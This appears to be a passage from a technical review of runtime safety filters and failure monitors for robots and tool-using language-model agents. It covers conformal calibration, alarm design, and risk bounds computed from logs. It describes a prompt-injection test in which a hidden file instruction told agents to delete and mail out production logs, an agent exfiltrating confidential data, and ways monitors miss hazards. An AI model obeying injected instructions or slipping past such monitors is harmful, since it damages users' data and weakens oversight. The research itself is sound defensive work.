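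Adding a safety margin can make the data used to calibrate it out of date. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a planner that shares its surroundings with other agents and calibrates its margin on data collected without one. Once the planner keeps the extra distance, the other agents react differently, and the earlier prediction errors no longer apply. The paper therefore looks for a margin that is still correct after the other agents react to it.

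*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead enlarges the margin before each change of policy. If $q_j$ is the margin for policy $\pi_j$, the margin for the next policy is

$$q_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|,$$

where $\beta$ limits how strongly a change in the policy can increase the prediction error. With a margin of 0.5 m, $\beta = 2$ m and a policy change of 0.1, the new margin is 0.7 m. The guarantee carries over, but only if $\beta$ is large enough, and large policy changes lead to very wide margins.

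A stop trigger causes the same problem when it hands control to a fallback, whose recovery movements may be missing from the calibration data. Cao and Bansal list this as one of the limits of their guarantee. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a world model's uncertainty as a failure alarm for two-armed robots, and it also acknowledges that its data are not exchangeable. The alarm still separated normal runs from failures well in experiments, but the calibration does not guarantee that result.

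### Adaptive conformal filtering

Instead of relying on a fixed calibration set, a filter can adjust its threshold as it runs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, describe such a method, called ACoFi. It starts from a learned Hamilton-Jacobi safety value and a fallback policy. Let $Q(z_t, a_t)$ be the safety value that the filter predicts for action $a_t$ in latent state $z_t$. One step later, the new observation allows a better estimate,

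$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z_t),\, V(z_{t+1})\},$$

which is the discounted safety recursion applied to the state that the agent really reached. ACoFi then repeats these steps:

1. Store the overestimate, $\max\{Q(z_t,a_t) - R_t,\, 0\}$.
2. Count an error, $\text{err}_t = 1$, if the overestimate exceeds the current allowance $q_t$. Otherwise $\text{err}_t = 0$.
3. Update the working error level: $\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$.
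4. Set the new allowance $q_{t+1}$ so that a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of the stored overestimates lies below it.
5. Allow the task policy's next action only if its predicted value is at least $q_{t+1} + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_{t+1})$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. Otherwise, use the fallback.

In the car experiments, the target $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the step size $\lambda$ was 0.05. Each error lowers the working level by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01, so the level stays steady on average when there is one error for every four correct steps. After about five errors in a row from the starting level, the allowance becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

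With $\gamma = 0.98$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a current margin of 5, an action needs a predicted value of about 0.2 if the filter has recently been accurate. If recent overestimates have raised the allowance to 0.6, the action needs about 0.8.

The guarantee requires no assumption about where the data come from. After $T$ steps,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{T\lambda},$$

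so the share of errors approaches the target in the long run. It is a share of all steps, including those under the fallback. If the fallback acts half the time without errors, up to 40% of the task policy's steps could be errors at a target of 20%.

Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold on a simulated car and on a Safety Gymnasium navigation task, using camera images in both. The table shows how many steps per run, on average, had a safety value below the required minimum. Car runs lasted about 600 steps and navigation runs 1,000.

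| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, same dynamics as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random changes to speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Navigation task | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

ACoFi used the fallback about twice as often as the fixed-threshold filter on the car with familiar dynamics. On the navigation task, the two filters used it about equally often, and both cut the goals reached from 5.9 per run to 1.2.

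These counts are based on the same learned safety value that controls the filter, not on collisions, so both the filter and the evaluation can miss an error in that value. Cao and Bansal observed this failure in their slippery zone. The learned value wrongly rose as the car sped up, ACoFi's overestimate stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. ACoFi checks whether the value function is consistent from one step to the next, and a function trained in a wrong world model can be consistent but wrong.

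Huriot and colleagues argue that UNISafe can be too cautious because it keeps the robot out of every unfamiliar region, including harmless ones. They did not test UNISafe, but Cao and Bansal did, on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any method, but it often classed the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. This supports the criticism for that task. ACoFi, however, can enter an unfamiliar region, and it can correct itself only after its first mistakes there.

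### A long-run error rate and a single crash

With ACoFi's settings, the right-hand side of the guarantee is $17/T$. Errors can occur on at most 21.7% of steps over 1,000 steps, and on at most 37% over 100 steps. For the first 21 steps, an error at every step would still satisfy the guarantee. At ten steps per second, that is about two seconds, the time the car in the earlier example needs to brake from 10 m/s.

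The errors can also cluster just before a failure. If a filter is wrong in all 20 steps before a crash and right in the other 980, its error rate is 2%, far below the target. A stricter target helps only slightly, since a target of 1% still permits about 30 errors in 1,000 steps. A long-run rate is useful when later successes can make up for earlier mistakes, as with a delivery robot that sometimes stops needlessly, but no later step can make up for an irreversible failure.

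Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft for this reason. They suggest carrying the adjusted threshold from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones. This works if the disturbance stays the same and the early mistakes are harmless.

Cao and Bansal's guarantee has the same weakness. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius their filter allows for. With their real-robot settings, the limit is 45% of steps plus $17/T$, and it holds with only 75% confidence. The evidence that their filter works well therefore comes from the experiments rather than from this bound.

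### What forecasts and prediction errors each reveal

A forecast can reveal a danger that the model predicts accurately, before anything unusual happens. Suppose a car is approaching a traffic queue on a dry road, and a good model correctly predicts its motion. A reactive check that compares predictions with observations finds no error until the impact, while a forecast shows the collision in time to brake.

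On ice, by contrast, the forecast still shows a safe stop, but the reactive check can detect that the car slows less than predicted when it first brakes. The drone's check of its disturbance bound worked the same way near the fan. Neither method detects a hazard that the model omits and the agent has not yet touched, such as the missing wall in Aguilar Martín's experiments.

Cao and Bansal compared both kinds of signal on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They tested four filters by replaying 20 failed and 20 successful action sequences in each of three conditions. All four filters prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the filter based on prediction errors still prevented most failures, but ACoFi and an unadjusted latent safety filter largely failed to do so. UNISafe's ensemble could flag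 the jerk in advance because it was an unfamiliar action.

In the third condition, the world model received images that were ten frames (about two-thirds of a second) old. The images and actions looked familiar, so UNISafe's disagreement stayed low. But the predictions no longer matched the incoming images, and the filter based on prediction errors prevented at least twice as many failures as any other. Its worst-case search took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters.

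Designers can also use separate models to make the forecast and check it. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, a monitor that tests a robot's committed actions against a separately trained world model, which stays fixed during the check. Separate training makes the models less likely to share mistakes, but they still can if they learned from the same data.

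### Combining the alarms

A system with two monitors can raise the alarm when either fires or only when both do. Suppose each monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, independently of the other.

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor | 96% | 9.75% |
| Both monitors | 64% | 0.25% |

Real monitors often react to the same evidence, so both the gains and the losses are usually smaller. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compared requiring both signals with requiring either one in FIPER, which monitors how unusual the current image is and how uncertain the robot's planned actions are. Requiring both greatly reduced false alarms and still predicted 91% of failures. The paper recommends the either-signal rule where failures could injure people or damage expensive equipment, because it fires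 earlier and misses fewer failures.

ReAP, the monitor by Liu and colleagues, combines a reactive detector with a forecast, whereas FIPER does not predict future states. In all four combinations of control model and simulated benchmark, raising the alarm when either part fired gave an earlier average warning than either part alone. For OpenVLA, the first alarm came 33% of the way through a failed run, eight percentage points earlier than with the forecast alone. Balanced accuracy, here calculated over whole runs, improved in three of the four combinations and fell slightly in the other.

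When Liu and colleagues replaced the robot's proposed actions with actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA fell from 0.76 to 0.67. This supports the explanation that the predictor outperformed the detector because it received the proposed actions as input.

### Alarms that only measure time

Earlier alarms and higher accuracy do not prove that a monitor detects danger. In many tests, a successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues to a time limit. If successes take at most 30 steps and failures last 48, a timer that raises an alarm at step 31 catches every failure with no false alarms.

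In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) calibrated such a clock in the same way as published monitors. On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for FIPER. On only the runs still going after a quarter of the maximum length, where a clock can do no better than 0.5, FIPER scored 0.53. FIPER did better on some other tasks, and the clock never significantly beat it when the score also rewarded early alarms.

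In a test with 816 new simulated runs, Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending a run, and the clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.97. They did not test ReAP, but its training labels rise steadily through each failed run, so elapsed time may explain part of its results too.

Even a correct warning may not be worth acting on. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored simulated robots to earlier points in their runs and compared the outcomes of different responses. When the response was to stop and reset, the harm from needless resets outweighed the benefit of early stops once false alarms exceeded 2.0% to 3.3% of cases, even with an otherwise ideal detector. A threshold calibrated to a 5% error level could therefore be too sensitive for such a robot.

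The affordable rate depends on what is at stake. If a share $p$ of runs fails, each early stop saves $B$ and each needless stop costs $C$, then a detector that catches every failure pays off as long as its false-alarm rate is below

$$\frac{p\,B}{(1-p)\,C}.$$

When 5% of runs fail, each caught failure saves 40 steps, and each false alarm wastes 100 steps, the detector is worth using only if it stops fewer than 2.1% of successful runs. If each failure instead breaks something worth 2,000 steps of work, this limit exceeds 100%, so the detector would be worth using even if it stopped every successful run.

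## Lookahead shields for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a task, issues a tool call (a software command such as "delete this file" or "click this button"), reads the result and chooses the next call. The record of everything so far is called the transcript. Some calls cannot be undone, and harm can build up over several steps that each look harmless. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that leaks confidential data by finding an internal file, moving it to a workspace folder and later creating a public link to that folder.

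### What state, action and failure become

| Concept | Car | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | Files, permissions, balances and the transcript |
| Action | Steering, braking | A tool call and its arguments |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion | Responses of software, websites and people |
| Failure set | Collisions | A wiped database, an overspent budget |
| Fallback policy | Braking | A corrected call, or a handover to a person |

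Actions are the easiest to define because the software accepts only certain calls. Their arguments still matter, since the same delete command can clear a temporary folder or a customer database.

The state is harder to define because the agent sees only text about the world. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use a language model's own latent state, computed from recent text. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reduce the transcript to a few yes/no facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent can write to files. Four such facts give at most 16 states, few enough for exact calculations, but the facts must include everything that affects what a tool call will do.

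Some failure sets have a natural measure of how far the agent is from failure. For an agent shopping online, Pandya and colleagues use the budget minus the total in the cart. Leaking a password has no such measure, because the password has either leaked or it hasn't.

### A guardrail that corrects the action

A shield around a language model is usually called a guardrail. Most guardrails block an unsafe output and leave the agent doing nothing, which does not help if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, which replaces the unsafe action. A single small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, serves as both monitor and recovery policy. It estimates the safety value of each possible action. If the agent's proposed action has a positive value, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise, ReGuard takes the action it scores highest.

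ReGuard learned with the discounted safety recursion, by trial and error in simulators that provide outcomes such as the distance to an obstacle. The learned score serves as the forecast, so ReGuard does not simulate the future at run time.

Text complicates the training because a sentence consists of many tokens (word fragments), but the world changes only when the sentence is complete. ReGuard treats each token as an action and updates the margin at the token that ends the reply. Models trained this way also tend to produce gibberish. The usual remedy is to penalize departures from the original model, but the penalty would distort the scores, whose sign separates safe from unsafe. ReGuard instead chooses only among tokens that are likely under the original model.

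The shopping test shows why the monitor has to look ahead. The agent could remove up to five items to get the cart within a $50 budget before checkout. Suppose two removals remain and the items cost $40, $30, $25 and $10. Removing the two most expensive leaves $35. If the agent removes the $10 item first, the cart gets cheaper, but the lowest total it can still reach is $55, which is over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o. The original Llama model succeeded with five, so ReGuard's improvement over it could be due to chance.

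In the driving test, a simulated car moved at 10 m/s. Every half second, a model read a description of the scene and chose left, straight or right. The table shows how each policy did when it drove the whole way.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's true state | 85% | 13% |
| ReGuard | 77% | 19% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions | 44% | 56% |
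| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 40% | 59% |

ReGuard's monitor rarely raised false alarms, rejecting only 1% of the actions from which the best possible policy could still have recovered. But it flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy would have failed, because it overestimated that policy's ability to recover.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three Llama models that drove the car. For each model, more runs reached the goal with ReGuard than with any other guardrail tested. One alternative was a monitor trained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. It barely improved the results, even when paired with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 82% of runs when driving alone, because it raised the alarm too late. The car covers 5 m per decision and has a turning radius of 12 m. If it is heading straight for the edge of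 the track, it must start turning 12 m away, but its next step would cross the edge only when it is within 5 m.

In the last test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. Its warnings cut failures from 55% to 25%. With a driver who ignored advice that did not sound urgent, failures fell only from 68% to 57%. ReGuard received the correct steering direction in advance, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could find the safe action.

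ReGuard has no formal guarantee. It also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which many software tasks lack, and each version covers only one definition of failure.

### A risk bound from the agent's logs

Baheri and Wei use a filter that lists the permitted calls for each state, always including HALT, which hands control to a person. They calculate an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls, using ordinary logs and no simulator.

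For each pair of state and call, the logs show how often each outcome followed. The true probabilities may differ from these frequencies, so Baheri and Wei consider every set of probabilities whose total difference from them is at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^m-2)\,R}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records for the pair, $m$ the number of possible outcomes and $R$ the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes. With probability $1-\delta$, these confidence sets contain the true probabilities for all pairs at once.

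Suppose a call has two possible outcomes and caused harm in 1% of 4,000 records. With 100 such pairs and 95% confidence, $\beta$ is 0.064. Up to half of $\beta$ can be added to the probability of harm, so the true probability could be as high as 4.2%. With 100 records, it could be as high as 21%. If the logs contain too few records of a call, the method allows any outcome probabilities, including certain harm.

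The bound then works backwards from the last call. Let $\bar p_k(s)$ be the highest possible probability of harm within $k$ calls from state $s$. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In every other state, $\bar p_0(s) = 0$ and

$$\bar p_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\; \max_{q \in C(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar p_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $D(s)$ contains the permitted calls and $C(s,a)$ the probabilities consistent with the logs. If the agent can repeat the call with a 4.2% risk ten times, the bound rises to 35%. To meet a risk budget of 5%, the filter has to forbid that call in some states. A search removes one permission at a time until the bound meets the budget, and it prefers to remove calls that the task rarely needs.

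Unlike Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which assumes that the agent takes the best available action, this recursion assumes the worst permitted one, so its bound holds for every controller that obeys the filter. Even if a language model chooses at random, uses the whole transcript or follows an attacker's instructions, its risk is an average over permitted calls and cannot exceed the worst case. A company can therefore replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

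Earlier outcomes affect which calls an agent makes later, so Baheri and Wei fix the number of logged records per pair in advance and discard the surplus. They checked the method in a grid world with known probabilities, where one filter had a risk bound of 7.2% and an exact worst-case risk of 0.9%. They also built filters from 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the bound. With the surplus discarded, the first filter forbade 50.5% of the pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used every record.

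### Tests in a file-system sandbox

A second test simulated a file system in which the agent had to obtain a confirmation and then change a protected file. The agent could cause harm either by giving itself access before the confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. Baheri and Wei built five filters from logs of 4,000 runs by a competent scripted agent that never did either, then let an adversary choose the worst calls each filter permitted.

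| Filter | Pairs forbidden | Harm under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% |
| Certifies only the scripted agent | 0% | 100% |
| Forbids calls logged fewer than ten times | 80.2% | 0% |
| Bayesian estimate | 8.3% | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 4.2% | 0% |

The first filter certified zero risk because it gave hazards missing from the logs a probability of zero. The scripted agent succeeded in 99% of runs with each filter, so the test does not show whether forbidding fewer calls helps the agent complete the task.

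Baheri and Wei then put three open-weights language models behind the same filter: the versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In 39 of 150 episodes, the first file contained a prompt injection attack, a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, and the fourth refusal in a row triggered HALT. The table shows the results with the models' randomness turned off.

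| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The filter prevented harm in all 1,050 episodes, including runs with randomness turned on. Without the filter, the largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The mid-sized model often tried to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked that call, the model went back for the confirmation, so its success rate rose.

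These results show that the filter works with controllers it was not built for, but they are weak evidence that it can find unknown dangers. The engineer had listed every possible outcome of each call, including the harmful ones, and the filter blocked the calls that could lead to harmful outcomes. If the engineer overlooks an outcome, the guarantee fails, no matter how many logs there are.

### How much the forecast contributes

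Other guardrails for language-model agents make an explicit forecast. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as the world model, and its failure analysis showed that the model's reasoning and the written safety policy limited its effectiveness. DreamGuard uses a small recurrent network that takes about 25 milliseconds per call. It scores both the immediate danger of a call and the risk accumulated over the transcript. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of recorded dangerous sequences, but in live tests its safety rate was only 73%, while it preserved 90% of task performance. Lin and colleagues calibrated its thresholds on safe runs, which limits false alarms but not missed hazards.

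In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as agents to find out whether such forecasts are responsible for the safety gains. When every eligible action had to pass a check based on a language model's forecast, all four scored 3 to 10 points higher on a 100-point safety scale for digital workflows. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one model and fell for the other three. Runs with the checks used about six times as many tokens on the digital workflows and three times as many on the household tasks. Forecasts also tended to miss more risks at longer horizons. Their overall accuracy could hold up despite this because most actions are harmless.

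Zhao and colleagues then altered the feedback to one of the agents, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Feedback on digital workflows | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Even inverted forecasts raised the safety score, probably because the agent got little done and so broke few rules. The normal forecast gave similar protection with almost no loss of completed tasks, so the forecast's content mattered. Verifying each action in a sandbox did not prevent later violations, because a call that is safe by itself can still enable a harmful one.

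### Where the errors begin

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies such errors by the stage at which safety-relevant information first goes wrong. The survey mainly covers physical agents, but its six stages also fit agents that use tools.

| Stage | Example for a tool-using agent |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The logs contain no example of a harmful call |
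| State and memory | The filter does not track whether the agent has a confirmation |
| Dynamics and imagination | A forecast misses a risk several calls ahead |
| Evaluation and planning | The failure set omits a harm, or the agent ignores a correct warning |
| Action and control | The alarm comes too late for the fallback |
| Feedback and update | The log pairs a blocked call with the result of its replacement |

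The right repair depends on where the first error occurred. Suppose an update makes an "archive" command delete the original files, and a filter built from older logs allows it. The forecast is wrong because the data are outdated, so a larger model trained on the same logs would not fix it. Baheri and Wei's bound remains valid when the language model is replaced, but not when the tools, the permissions or the definition of harm change. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) models the agent and its environment together, so its forecasts may also become outdated when the language model changes.

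Errors in the state are harder to notice. Baheri and Wei tested whether earlier states still affected outcomes once the current state and call were known. They found no effect for any of the 15 state-call pairs they could test in the sandbox. When they removed the fact about confirmation from the state, they found an effect for four of seven pairs. The test can show that the state lacks important facts, but not that it is complete. The error from small omissions can also accumulate over calls. If the hidden history can change a call's outcome probabilities by a total of 0.1, the bound over ten calls rises by up to 0.5.

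Methods from robotics only partly help with rare harms. Nakamura and colleagues could record 150 spills of sweets, but a company cannot deliberately leak its customers' data to collect examples. It can stage some failures in a copy of its software, though the copy may not reproduce how outsiders react to a payment or a message. Baheri and Wei avoid the need for examples by assuming the worst about unfamiliar calls, but this works only for harms an engineer has anticipated.

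Without a distance measure, a shield also lacks the gradual warning that a shrinking distance provides as a car nears an obstacle. The probability of harm can replace distance, as in Baheri and Wei's bound, but it may jump from one call to the next. Bounds that assume similar actions have similar results do not help either, because changing one character in a file path can change which files a command deletes.

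### Asking a person

People often have more time to intervene with software than with a moving car, because a file command can usually wait for approval without causing damage. Baheri and Wei go further and assume that HALT is safe from every state that is not already unsafe. This is false for a half-finished database transfer, or for the household robot that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe, which must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot halts outside the kitchen and the operator takes 15 minutes to respond, the halt causes the failure. The robot has to switch off the stove first or ask early enough for someone to return.

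The risk bound also covers only harm that occurs before the handover. If the operator reads the injected instruction and approves the deletion, the bound does not count that harm. A filter that halts every task immediately has a bound of zero but is useless. The smallest Qwen model came close to this with its randomness turned off, as it began every episode with a forbidden call and eventually handed all 150 tasks to a person.

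Asking the agent to try again can reduce handovers to a person, but it may prevent less unsafe behaviour than halting the agent. In the household tests by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, asking the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Their strictest halting rule cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but completed fewer tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the time from the alarm until the person has control. If a payment goes through in two seconds and the operator needs a minute to take control, the agent must ask before submitting it.
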